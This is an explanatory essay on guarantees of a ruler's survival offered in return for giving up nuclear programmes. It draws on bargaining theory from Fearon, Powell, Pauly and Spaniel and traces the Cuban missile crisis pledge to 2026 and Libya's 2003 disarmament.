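# Guaranteeing a ruler's survival in return for restraint in strategic technology

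## Why a ruler's own survival enters the bargain

A regime-survival guarantee is a promise by one state, the guarantor, not to remove the ruler of another country, or to protect him from removal. "Regime" here means the ruler and the small group through which he holds power, as distinct from the state and its people. Governments have offered such guarantees, and rulers have demanded them, in return for restraint in strategic technology, which has mostly meant nuclear weapons and missiles. The best-known cases are Cuba, Libya, North Korea and Iran, and the question has now also come up for advanced artificial intelligence.

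These promises exist because a deal that is good for a country can be dangerous for the ruler who decides whether to accept it. A government that gives up a weapons programme might get trade, an end to sanctions and a lower risk of war, leaving most citizens better off. The ruler shares in those gains, but he may also have relied on the programme to keep foreign armies out and his own generals loyal. If he falls three years later, the country keeps its trade, but he may well be in prison or dead.

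### What a guarantor can promise

A ruler has several different things to fear, and a promise that covers one of them may do nothing about the rest.

The simplest promise a guarantor can make is not to attack, because it requires no action. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this a negative assurance ("I mean you no harm") and distinguishes it from a positive one, in which a state promises to act ("I will defend you").

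Help against a revolt at home is a much larger request. The guarantor has to send troops, money or intelligence just when the ruler looks least worth saving. It is hard to imagine many governments doing this for a former enemy. A patron, an outside power that protects a regime out of self-interest, is more likely to do it.

A guarantor can also offer the ruler personal safety after he leaves office, usually through exile or immunity from prosecution. This protects him but not his regime, and it depends on courts, successors and future governments that did not sign the agreement.

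A ruler can also be offered wealth or status, such as a pension, a title or a seat at summits. These are private benefits, meaning they go to the ruler or his circle and not to the country at large. They often serve as side payments, which are benefits from outside the matter in dispute that one party gives another to make it accept a deal. The guarantor can provide some of them in advance, so the ruler needs less trust, but they do not protect him from military attack.

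### The commitment problem

A ruler has a reason to refuse a guarantee even if the guarantor is sincere when it signs. The standard account of that reason comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is destructive, there should be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two reasons why rational leaders still fail to reach one. They hide their strength and resolve from each other, and they face a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a certain deal but know that one of them will later gain by breaking it.

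Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a dead man cannot retaliate in the next round. A ruler who has disarmed is in a fairly similar position. In his commitment models, the deal fails even though each side fully understands what the other wants.

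The problem is worst when the thing under negotiation is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it expected him to use the advantage to press for more. A ruler who hands over a weapons programme likewise bargains from a weaker position about everything else, including the promise he got in return.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, brought several versions of this under one condition. Let M₁ and M₂ be what each side could secure for itself by force, V the value of everything the two have to divide now and in the future, and δ (a number between 0 and 1) the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. Bargaining breaks down when

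δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > V − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much stronger side 1 becomes from one period to the next. The right side is the surplus that peace leaves for the two sides to share. So a deal fails when the shift in power exceeds that surplus. The outcome depends on the size and speed of the shift, which is why *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the months before one state builds superintelligence.

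An obvious response is to disarm in small steps. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which one side gives up territory in small pieces, and the two sides never fight as long as each concession changes the odds of victory only slightly. But at every step, the stronger side demands just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between fighting and giving in. A ruler who disarms in stages might therefore avoid war but gradually lose everything he wanted the weapon for.

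### When the ruler's stake differs from the country's

So far the state has been a single actor. Fearon makes this assumption deliberately, setting aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, though he thinks such leaders matter a good deal in practice. In one part of his article, Powell instead models two factions competing for control of the state. The faction in power takes most of the country's resources but must leave its rivals enough to deter a coup.

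Suppose, for illustration, that the ruling faction keeps 80% of whatever the country ends up with if it stays in power, and 20% if it loses power. It has a 60% chance of staying in power if it settles, and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. The country would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake. If the country acted as one, it would accept any settlement worth at least 54% of the whole, and its opponent would concede up to 64%, so there would be ample room for a deal. But the ruling faction does better by fighting unless the settlement gives the country about 71%, which is more than the opponent would concede. War reduces the total, but the faction can expect a larger share of what the country gets. This happens only when fighting strengthens the faction's hold on power, and the same reasoning applies to a weapon that does so.

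*Political Bias and War* (2007), by the economists Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, measures the gap between a leader's incentives and his country's. It defines a leader's political bias as his share of the gains from a conflict divided by his share of what the conflict puts at risk. The gains can include recognition and power as well as wealth. A leader who would receive 30% of the gains but holds only 10% of the wealth at risk has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the country as a whole would. The bias can also be below 1, for instance when an elected leader expects to lose office if the country is defeated.

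In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and even odds of winning a war. War costs each side 10% of its wealth, and the winner takes 40% of the loser's. An unbiased leader expects to lose 10 by fighting, so he would pay up to 10 to avoid it. A leader with a bias above 1.5, meaning he counts each unit gained more than 1.5 times, wants to attack. A leader with a bias of 3 values war at 130 and peace with a payment of 10 at the same amount, so a deal with an unbiased opponent is barely possible. If both leaders have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war.

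More generally, a transfer prevents war when only one side wants to fight and the other is willing to pay at least the minimum that side would accept. Two unbiased leaders can always find such a payment. This assumes that the receiver can commit to peace afterwards. Otherwise the payment may backfire, because it weakens the payer and strengthens the receiver. In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a transfer of 8 keeps the peace but a transfer of 10 leads to an attack, because the extra 2 tips the military balance.

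In their model, a leader who would take a large share of the spoils of war also takes that share of any payment, so a modest sum can outweigh a strong personal interest in war. But once such payments are available, a country can gain from having a leader biased toward war, because he extracts more from its rivals. Buying off dangerous rulers may therefore produce more of them over time, and some of them end up in wars when nobody can foresee how strong each side will be.

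### The assurance dilemma

States usually back a demand to disarm with a threat, but whatever a state does to make its threat more credible tends to make it harder to believe that it won't punish a ruler who complies. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. A state strong enough to frighten a ruler into disarming is also strong enough to strike him once he has disarmed. Pauly thinks this helps explain why, by one count he cites, stronger states got what they demanded through threats only 36% of the time.

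Iraq in the 1990s shows what happens when a ruler doubts the promise. The United States wanted Saddam Hussein to give up his weapons programmes, and he destroyed much of what he had. But his circle came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. In recorded meetings, he told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or without them, which implied that defiance would leave him no worse off.

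Pauly finds several ways a state can be punished after it complies, even when the state making the threat is sincere, and he pairs each with a remedy. In one, the target faces several demands and expects to be punished over one even if it yields on another. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders saw no point in yielding on nuclear weapons because they expected sanctions over apartheid anyway. The remedy is to tie each demand to its own punishment, so that a partial concession brings partial relief.

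Coalitions cause a different problem because they contain spoilers, which are people, factions or allies able to wreck a deal that others have made. When a British garrison surrendered Fort William Henry to the French in 1757, France's Native allies attacked the retreating column. They had come a long way for plunder and did not accept the terms. A state that wants the ruler to believe its promise has to show that it can restrain, buy off or exclude such parties.

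A ruler who admits to a secret programme may give his enemies new grounds to punish him. Iraq tended to admit only what it thought the inspectors already knew. The remedy is for inspectors to show the ruler what they know first, because he will confess more readily if they can prove that he won't be telling them anything new.

Pauly distinguishes a ruler's fear of being punished right after a concession from the fear that the other side will change its mind years later. He considers the immediate fear more important because a deal can still happen if only the distant fear remains. That seems right about why rulers sign, but it is less convincing on whether they were wise to, since American and British airpower helped topple Muammar Qaddafi eight years after Libya accepted such a deal. Untangling demands when a deal is made does not bind the leaders who take office later.

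### Deals that enforce themselves

If outsiders cannot bind themselves, the ruler may want to keep some means of punishing them. In *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, Spaniel (2019) works out when this is enough. He models a state that could build nuclear weapons, at a cost, and a rival that would lose power if the state did. If the rival can credibly threaten preventive war, or if the weapons cost too much, the state does not build and gets nothing for its restraint. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions roughly in proportion to what the programme is worth, and the state accepts.

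Latent capability, the knowledge and equipment with which a state could restart a programme it has stopped, keeps the rival to the bargain without an outside enforcer. If the rival drops the concessions, the restrained state resumes the programme. The rival then faces the weapon it made concessions to avoid, and both states lose the savings from restraint.

Spaniel himself identified a weakness in this mechanism in the abstract of a 2016 talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (Stanford FSI). A state that expects to lose the ability to build a weapon later may build one now. The two parties therefore disagree about what disarmament should involve. The guarantor wants the equipment shipped out and the scientists moved to other jobs, but each step gives it less reason to keep its promises.

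Spaniel's players are also states, and a ruler is in a worse position than his state. Latent capability probably protects the flow of benefits better than it protects the ruler himself, because restarting a programme takes time. If a rival lets aid lapse or brings sanctions back, the ruler is still in office and can respond by restarting it. An air campaign can remove him in a few months, before restarting would help.

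### How small the risk of betrayal has to be

A simple calculation brings these pieces together. The figures are illustrative and describe no real ruler. Suppose he survives in power with probability 0.90 if he keeps the weapon. If he disarms and the guarantor keeps its promise, the figure rises to 0.95, because sanctions end and the threat of war recedes. If he disarms and the guarantor breaks its promise, it falls to 0.40. Writing q for the chance of a breach, he accepts only if

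0.95(1 − q) + 0.40q ≥ 0.90

which gives q ≤ 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. That is the limit for the whole life of the deal. Spread evenly over eight years, it comes to roughly 1.2% a year. An American guarantor holds two presidential elections in that time.

The limit is so low because disarming improves the ruler's chances of survival by only five points if all goes well and cuts them by fifty if it does not. The terms of the deal can change this, as the next table shows.

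| Case | Highest chance of breach he can accept | Per year over eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 9% | 1.2% |
| A private benefit worth 0.05 to him | 18% | 2.5% |
| Latent capability lifts survival after a breach to 0.70 | 20% | 2.8% |
| A stronger threat cuts survival with the weapon to 0.80 | 27% | 3.9% |

A private benefit that the ruler values as much as a five-point increase in his chance of survival doubles the risk he will accept. That assumes he keeps the benefit even after a breach. If he loses it along with his protection, the most risk he will accept is closer to 17%. Pauly objects that bribes do nothing about the sources of suspicion, and the arithmetic supports this, since the money raises the risk the ruler can tolerate without changing the risk itself.

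The stronger threat appears to work best only if q, the ruler's estimate of the chance of betrayal, is held fixed. The assurance dilemma is that a stronger threat also raises q. If the bombers that cut his chance of survival with the weapon to 80% also persuade him that the chance of betrayal is 30%, he still refuses.

### Assurances and guarantees

A ruler can learn something about q from the wording of a promise. Diplomats use "guarantee" for a binding commitment to defend another state, and "assurance" for a weaker political promise to respect its security. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees* quotes Steven Pifer, an American negotiator in the talks over Ukraine's nuclear weapons, as saying that the Americans used "assurances" because "we were not prepared to extend a military commitment."

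Scholars use "assurance" more broadly. Jeffrey Knopf's definition of security assurances, quoted by Bowen and Lentini, covers all attempts to convince a state that the senders "either will not cause or will not allow" harm to its security. It therefore includes both promises not to harm the state and promises to protect it. *Security Assurances and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2012), edited by Knopf, was the first study of how well such promises work overall to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, it applies thirteen propositions to seven cases.

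Under Knopf's definition, the recipient of an assurance is a state, and the sender promises to respect that state's security. A ruler who accepts an assurance in those terms receives no promise about his own position. If his own officers depose him but the state's borders remain intact, the guarantor can still have honoured the assurance in full.

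## Cuba, 1962: a promise not to invade

In October 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy agreed, on conditions, to give assurances that the United States would not invade it. Fidel Castro, whose government those assurances protected, took no part in the exchange. He stayed in power for more than forty years afterwards.

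Castro had good reason to want protection. In April 1961 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA had landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow him. The following year the Soviet Union began installing missiles on the island. An American spy plane photographed the sites, and Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine.

### The letters of 26 to 28 October

Khrushchev made his first offer on 26 October. In the excerpts that the State Department has published, he proposed that Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba if the United States declared that it would not invade or support any other force that meant to. He only hinted at removing the missiles already there, writing that without a threat to Cuba, the question of destroying them "would look different."

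The next day he broadcast a second message with a clearer offer and greater demands. He would remove the missiles if the United States removed its own from Turkey. He also wanted a much broader promise about Cuba. Washington would pledge at the UN Security Council to respect the island's borders and sovereignty, stay out of its internal affairs, and stop anyone else from attacking it from American territory. Moscow would promise the same about Turkey.

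Kennedy replied that evening on the basis of the first letter. In the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), he asked that work on the missile bases stop first. The Soviet Union would then remove the weapons under UN observation and promise, "with suitable safeguards," not to bring in more. Once the UN had adequate arrangements to ensure that these commitments were carried out and continued, the United States would lift the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba." Kennedy said he was confident that other countries in the hemisphere would do the same.

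This was much less than Khrushchev had asked for. Kennedy omitted the promises not to interfere in Cuba's internal affairs or support other forces. He ruled out only an invasion, and he would give even that assurance only after the inspectors had arrived.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Kennedy also secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey within a few months. The secrecy spared him a quarrel with his allies and with voters, but it prevented Khrushchev from showing what he had won. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from office two years later, and the retreat from Cuba was one of their several grievances.

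Khrushchev accepted on 28 October and announced that he had ordered his officers to dismantle the weapons and ship them home. He wrote that he trusted Kennedy's statement that there would be "no attack, no invasion of Cuba" by the United States or any other country in the hemisphere. Kennedy had made only a conditional offer, but Khrushchev treated it as a promise already made and began to disarm on that basis.

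### Why nobody signed it

Castro would not let UN inspectors into Cuba. His government was angry that Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the missiles without consulting it, and Soviet envoys worked hard to calm the Cubans, according to Soviet documents collected by the Wilson Center. Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) quotes a letter of 26 October in which Castro had urged Khrushchev to answer an American invasion by eliminating the danger "forever," which meant nuclear war.

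Soviet officers controlled the missiles, so Castro could not keep them, but he refused to let inspectors into Cuba. Because Kennedy had made his promise not to invade conditional on inspection, this refusal gave Washington a reason to withhold the formal pledge that would have protected Castro.

Kennedy probably did not want a formal pledge. He told his crisis advisers on 16 November that he wanted no protocol, "but merely a statement of our position," according to the State Department's *Summary Record of the 26th Meeting of the Executive Committee*. John McCloy, one of his negotiators in New York, said the Americans had frightened the Soviets off a protocol by telling them that Congress would have to approve it. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, pointed out that a statement about not invading sounded like preparation for an invasion once it included all the necessary conditions.

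Kennedy suggested that the United States would invade only if Cuba became a military threat to its neighbours or if civil war broke out there. He added that those in the room would privately understand that this covered only the next two years, which would have taken it to the 1964 presidential election. The civil war exception would have been the more dangerous one for Castro, because a ruler most needs protection from outside intervention during a revolt, and Washington had already tried to start one.

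In public, Kennedy mentioned neither the civil-war exception nor the time limit. At *The President's News Conference* of 20 November 1962, he announced that Khrushchev would also withdraw his IL-28 bombers, and he lifted the quarantine. He said there would be "peace in the Caribbean" if all offensive weapons left Cuba and stayed out, under adequate verification, and if Cuba was not used to export "aggressive Communist purposes." He added that he would not abandon political and economic efforts against subversion from Cuba. When a reporter asked whether he had guaranteed Castro against every possible enemy, Kennedy told him to reread the statement.

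Khrushchev saw the weakness of his position. On 11 December he asked Kennedy to record both sides' commitments in documents registered with the UN. He wrote that the Soviet Union had already removed its missiles and bombers, as anyone could see, but the American commitment was long-term, so nobody could show in the same way that it had been kept. He hoped that it would outlast Kennedy's time in the White House. Khrushchev, having moved first, was describing the commitment problem. Kennedy answered that he still needed assurances about the weapons and about Cuba's own behaviour, and the talks in New York petered out.

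### The restatement of 1970

The promise next came up at a high level in August 1970, when Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, called on Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. Vorontsov brought a note in which Moscow complained that Cuban exiles had resumed sabotage from American territory. Moscow also said that it still held to the 1962 understanding and expected Washington to do the same. Kissinger asked Vorontsov what he thought the understanding was. Vorontsov replied that the United States would not invade Cuba by military force, and that an oral confirmation would be enough. The records of the meeting appear in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, part of the State Department's series on foreign relations.

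Kissinger's staff had to reread the old letters to find out what the United States had promised. An aide concluded in the resulting memorandum that the understanding was implicit and "never formally buttoned down." The Soviets had not agreed to acceptable verification, because of Castro, and the Americans had never made a formal pledge. Even so, the Soviets had removed their missiles and the Americans had not invaded.

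On 7 August Kissinger replied to Vorontsov that he took the understanding to mean the Soviet Union would put no offensive weapons of any kind, and no nuclear weapons, on Cuban soil. In return, he said, the United States would not try to change Cuba's "governmental structure" by military force.

That promise comes closer to guaranteeing the regime's survival than anything in Kennedy's letters. Kennedy had offered assurances against invading Cuba, whereas Kissinger ruled out using force to change its government and did not make this conditional on inspection. But he made the promise privately to a Soviet diplomat, so Castro was again excluded from a discussion of his own survival.

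The Nixon administration also acted on the understanding. After the FBI reported that exiles in Miami had hired two boats to sink a Soviet tanker on its way to Cuba, the Coast Guard went out to protect the ship, and Kissinger offered this to Vorontsov as proof of good faith. In Pauly's terms, the guarantor was restraining a spoiler. The understanding constrained Moscow too. That September, Kissinger protested about a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. The National Security Archive has published documents on the episode.

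### What the pledge left open

The promise did not stop the United States from trying to overthrow or kill Castro by other means. In June 1963 Kennedy approved a new programme of sabotage against the Cuban economy. On 22 November 1963, the day Kennedy was shot, a CIA officer in Paris offered a Cuban official a poison pen to use on Castro. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church reported evidence of at least eight CIA plots to assassinate Castro between 1960 and 1965. These actions did not break the promise as Kennedy had worded it, because they were not invasions, but such a promise might not reassure a ruler who cares mainly about staying alive.

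Economic pressure also continued, as Kennedy had said openly in November 1962 that it would. LeoGrande and Kornbluh (2026), in *Is the United States on the Verge of Military Intervention in Cuba*, trace the purpose of the embargo to a 1960 State Department memorandum in which Lester Mallory recommended weakening Cuba's economy to cause hunger, desperation and the "overthrow of government."

### Why no invasion came

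Some evidence suggests that the promise itself restrained Washington. Nixon had no sympathy for Castro, yet his administration reaffirmed the understanding within three days of the Soviet request and sent ships to keep exiles from disrupting it.

But the Soviet Union stood behind the promise, and it is hard to separate the promise's effect from that of Soviet power. If the United States had invaded, Moscow would have had no reason to keep missiles off the island, assuming it still had an ally there, and it could have retaliated elsewhere, such as in Berlin. As in Spaniel's model, the Soviet Union could restart what it had stopped, and it had given up only a small part of its arsenal. Khrushchev was therefore never like a ruler who disarms and can only hope that the other side keeps its word. Castro had no such power and relied on a patron that had just shown it would bargain without him.

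The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 provides a rough test of whether Soviet protection explains why the United States did not invade Cuba. Cuba lost its patron, which had received the American promise and could punish a breach. The United States still did not invade in the 35 years that followed, so Soviet protection cannot be the whole explanation.

That leaves the casualties an invasion would cause and how little there was to gain from one. The risk of heavy casualties was plain even in 1962. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, titled one chapter of *Thirteen Days* (1969), his memoir of the crisis, "Expect very heavy casualties in an invasion." Rusk remarked at the meeting of 16 November that Khrushchev knew the Americans were not going to invade. The potential gains have not grown since. Chatham House's *How far will Trump push Cuba?* (2026) points out that Cuba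 has no vast oil reserves or untapped minerals, and that even its sugar industry has collapsed. LeoGrande and Kornbluh add that an occupying power would become responsible for more than 10 million people who are short of food, medicine, fuel and electricity.

The promise probably mattered most while Moscow could punish the United States for breaking it. Since then, the losses the United States would suffer in an invasion seem to have been the main deterrent. Kennedy privately set a two-year limit on the promise, which also counts against the idea that it lasted because he meant it to.

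### The pledge in 2026

The Trump administration now says openly that it wants a different government in Havana. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whose country had supplied Cuba with oil. The administration then cut off that oil, threatened tariffs on other suppliers and widened its sanctions. Averre (2026) reports in *Trump’s Cuban Revolution is stuck in limbo* that Cuba's national grid failed, partly or completely, at least six times between January and September. In May American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Raúl Castro, Fidel's brother and successor, over the 1996 shooting down of two civilian planes. Maduro had also been under indictment when American forces seized him, and LeoGrande and Kornbluh read the charges against Castro as a threat to seize him too.

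The administration has not attacked Cuba. By August it had shelved military action in favour of economic pressure, according to anonymous sources cited in *U.S. Intensifies Economic Pressure as Military Options Against Cuba Take a Backseat* (Aguilar, 2026). One analyst told Averre that the war with Iran had drawn forces away from the Caribbean and made another military operation politically riskier. But the administration's goal has not changed. In November Trump told a radio host, "I want to get Cuba done before I leave" (Silver, 2026, *Donald Trump Just Shocked the World*). Later that month, after the Republicans had lost the midterm elections, an American official still expected the "collapse of the regime" (Soto, 2026, *U.S. Official Issues Stern Warning to Cuban Regime*).

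The United States is seeking the change in Cuba's government that Kissinger said it would not bring about by force. As of late November 2026, it was relying on economic pressure and threats, which the understanding never covered.

Cuba's concessions have also brought little relief. The government passed sweeping reforms to attract private investment, as Washington had demanded, but the sanctions kept growing. AP's *Cuba says US sanctions are blocking its efforts to open the economy* (2026) reports that Cuba's UN ambassador wanted to know why. Even a president who wanted to reward Havana would have limited power to do so, because Congress wrote the embargo into law in 1992 and 1996.

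Cuba and Russia have the most reason to cite the promise of 1962, but their officials have recently made other arguments. In May Cuba's deputy foreign minister defended his country's right to arm itself by appealing to international law and the UN Charter. According to Lenta.ru's *МИД России ответил на вопрос о готовности помочь Кубе в случае вторжения* (2026), a reporter asked the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, in June whether Russia would help Cuba if the Americans invaded. She promised solidarity, diplomatic support and what material aid Russia could manage, but did not mention 1962. The promise still appears in American commentary. *Will Trump Break JFK’s Agreement on Cuba?*, written by the libertarian Jacob Hornberger and published by the Ron Paul Institute, treats it as a commitment that still binds the United States.

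### Cuba as a model for North Korea

In May 2018 Trump called off a summit with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. His national security adviser, John Bolton, had held up Libya's disarmament as a model for the talks, and North Korean officials knew that Qaddafi had later been overthrown and killed. The Cipher Brief's *North Korea's Denuclearization*, an article from the same week, proposed Cuba as a better precedent, since Castro had stayed in power and survived. Under its proposal, the United States would promise not to invade North Korea and would lift sanctions gradually as Kim disarmed.

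The sanctions relief improves on 1962, because Kennedy's promise did not cover economic pressure. The comparison is weaker on disarmament because, as the article concedes, the missiles in Cuba were never Castro's, while Kim controls his own arsenal. Khrushchev could risk removing the missiles before he had a firm promise because he was giving up only a few dozen and kept the rest of the Soviet arsenal. Kim would be giving up the only nuclear weapons he has, and his survival would then depend on the promise. The article also states that no nuclear warheads ever reached Cuba, but Kennedy announced in November 1962 that Moscow had reported withdrawing all its nuclear weapons from the island.

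## Libya, 2003 to 2011: disarmament and the fall of Qaddafi

In December 2003 Muammar Qaddafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after American and British officials persuaded him that they did not mean to overthrow him. In March 2011 the United States and Britain began bombing his forces in a civil war, and that October Libyan rebels captured and killed him. Qaddafi's case tests more directly than Castro's whether a ruler can trade weapons for safety, because Qaddafi negotiated through his own envoys and gave up his own programmes. Castro had survived a bargain that others made over Soviet missiles.

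### How Washington dropped regime change

Qaddafi began seeking a nuclear weapon in 1970, mostly for prestige and to match Israel. In April 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a Berlin nightclub, American aircraft bombed Libya and hit one of his homes. He now wanted a bomb to deter the United States. In *They Will Laugh at Us*, his chapter on Libya, Pauly argues that American threats were credible from then on but could achieve nothing, because Washington wanted Qaddafi himself gone and no concession could make him safe.

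In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991, and the UN imposed sanctions the following year. The victims' families became a powerful lobby in Washington, where even talking to Libya was now politically damaging. Pauly cites interviews in which Libyan officials recalled trying to offer up the nuclear programme before the UN sanctions began, and meeting little interest. They concluded that they would gain nothing by disarming. In 1995 the regime revived the programme with help from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology on the black market.

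In 1998 Washington changed course and, together with Britain, proposed that the UN suspend its sanctions once Libya sent the two Lockerbie suspects to the Netherlands for trial. American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Each demand was now tied to separate sanctions, so Libya could settle Lockerbie first. Washington's motive was mostly practical, as support for the UN sanctions was running out and Russia, China, the Arab League and the Organisation of African Unity were all pushing for a compromise.

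Qaddafi still worried that a trial might become a way to bring him down. *Who “Won” Libya?* (Jentleson and Whytock, 2006) quotes a letter of February 1999 in which Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, assured him that the suspects would not be "used to undermine the Libyan regime." Nelson Mandela also vouched for this. Libya handed the two men over in April, and the UN suspended its sanctions. The promise covered only the trial, and Washington and London appear to have kept it.

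Secret talks between Libyan, American and British officials began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered to end its weapons programmes at the first session. The Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because of the victims' families and partly because their intelligence showed no urgent weapons threat. They broke off the talks in 2000 because they feared a leak during the presidential campaign.

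The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American threats far more frightening. According to Libya's foreign minister, Abdul Rahman Shalgham, President George W. Bush sent word through the president of Algeria that if Qaddafi did not get rid of his weapons, Bush would destroy them and everything else. Qaddafi gave the Americans intelligence on al-Qaeda. He also paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges. William Burns, who had taken over the talks, found the Libyans nervous about hidden agendas and told them Washington had no interest in regime change.

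### The talks of 2003

In October 2002 Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to Qaddafi about opening negotiations on his weapons. The breakthrough came the following March, when Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the British intelligence service MI6 that Libya wanted to clear the air. American and British forces were then preparing to invade Iraq. A British officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, the day the war began, according to *Cooperation in Libya WMD* (2017), a case study in the CIA's journal. In *One Year Later in Libya*, Cirincione and Prasad (2004) instead credit the approach to Musa Kusa, Qaddafi's intelligence chief, who later did most of the negotiating.

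The first three meetings, between April and August, achieved little. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met Kusa in Europe. Meanwhile, Qaddafi told *Le Figaro* that once Bush had finished with Iraq, it would soon be clear whether Iran, Saudi Arabia or Libya was a target. Saif later said that his father suspected an ambush, in which the West would take his only deterrent and then leave him isolated anyway. Kappes and Allen met Qaddafi in Tripoli in September, in an office that American bombers had targeted in 1986. He angrily denied having weapons of mass destruction.

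Both governments hid the talks from people who might wreck them. Bush put the CIA in charge because it could keep a secret better than the State Department. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, wanted a larger role, and British officials pressed the White House to keep him out. The Israelis knew nothing about the talks. Just before the first meeting in Geneva, the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak walked into the hotel breakfast room where Kappes was waiting with his British colleague. The colleague rushed off to steer the Libyans to another floor.

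Early in October American and British intelligence diverted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Bolton, who did not know about the talks, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the CIA's director, George Tenet, stopped him. Instead, Kappes and Allen flew to Libya on 7 October and privately showed Kusa their evidence. The Libyans could now admit to the programme while revealing little that the Americans could not already prove. Within two weeks they let in a team of inspectors. Saif said afterwards that this discretion had convinced his father that the two governments were not looking for a pretext to attack.

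On that first visit the Libyans still claimed they had wanted only nuclear power. On 20 November, at a small hotel in the Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing centrifuges with the head of the Libyan programme. According to a Libyan transcript, Kappes remarked that in other circumstances Colin Powell, the secretary of state, might have talked about such evidence at the UN, as he had before the invasion of Iraq. Kappes also delivered a message from Bush expressing his "personal desire for friendship." When a second team arrived in December, the Libyans admitted they had wanted a weapon and handed over the warhead designs they had bought from Khan.

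On 13 December American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein near Tikrit. Qaddafi, who was days away from an announcement, suggested postponing it and again asked for assurances that the United States would not try to remove him. On 16 December negotiators spent six hours in a London club arguing over the text of his statement. Blair telephoned him a day or two later (Pauly gives both 17 and 18 December). Qaddafi said he did not want to look as though he had surrendered, and feared an attack if he admitted to having the weapons. Blair told him that the United States and Britain would respond positively if he was explicit about the programmes and ending them. On 19 December Shalgham announced that Libya had decided "with its own free will" to give up the programmes, and Qaddafi endorsed the decision in a single written sentence.

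### What Libya asked for and what it was told

Early in the talks the Libyans had asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees. The Americans and British replied that Libya would have to disarm before they guaranteed anything. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that Libya wanted a strong commitment to the regime's survival and did not get one. By her account, the negotiators did signal that they would sell Libya military equipment, but it remains unclear exactly what they promised and how each side understood it.

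Qaddafi received a series of personal assurances. When he asked in October whether the United States would keep its commitments, Kappes answered that Bush was "a man of his word," but would be very serious-minded if he felt that someone had dishonoured it. On 19 December Bush said publicly that leaders who abandoned such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States, a friendly statement that committed him to very little.

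Saif described the deal differently. *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament* (Cigar 2012) quotes him telling a Saudi-owned newspaper that the United States "has committed itself to defend us." The American and British accounts of the talks contain no such commitment. Saif may have misunderstood what he heard, or he may have been trying to win over the deal's many Arab critics.

He also told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's hardest worries was that disarming would make it easier for Western powers to support a popular uprising later. Qaddafi had therefore foreseen Western support for an uprising, which eventually led to his death, but he accepted assurances that did not mention it.

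### Why Qaddafi agreed

Pauly codes seven moments in the dispute by how credible and severe the threat looked to the Libyan government, how credible the assurance looked, and whether Libya made a nuclear concession.

| Date | Credibility of threat | Severity of threat | Credibility of assurance | Nuclear concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Low | Low | Not coded | No |
| 1986 | High | High | Low | No |
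| 1995 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1998 | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2001 | Higher | High | Low | No |
| March 2003 | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |
| December 2003 | Higher | Higher | High | Yes |

For 1986 and 1995, Pauly blames the size of the American demand more than the lack of assurance. His argument rests mainly on the last two rows. The threat was as great in March 2003 as in December, but Libya conceded only after the assurance had improved.

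During the 2004 election campaign, Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, gave the simpler explanation that the invasion of Iraq had frightened Qaddafi into surrender. Cheney often pointed out that Libya's announcement came five days after Saddam's capture. But the timing contradicts this explanation, because the Libyans had handed over the warhead designs before American troops found Saddam. News of the capture made Qaddafi hesitate.

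The broader claim that the war frightened Qaddafi is harder to dismiss. Saif made his approach while about 250,000 American troops were in the region. Around September, when the occupation of Iraq ran into serious resistance, Qaddafi seemed to lose interest in disarming. He also spent the four years after Libya's 1999 offer buying centrifuges, which weakens the common argument that the offer proves he had decided to disarm long before the war.

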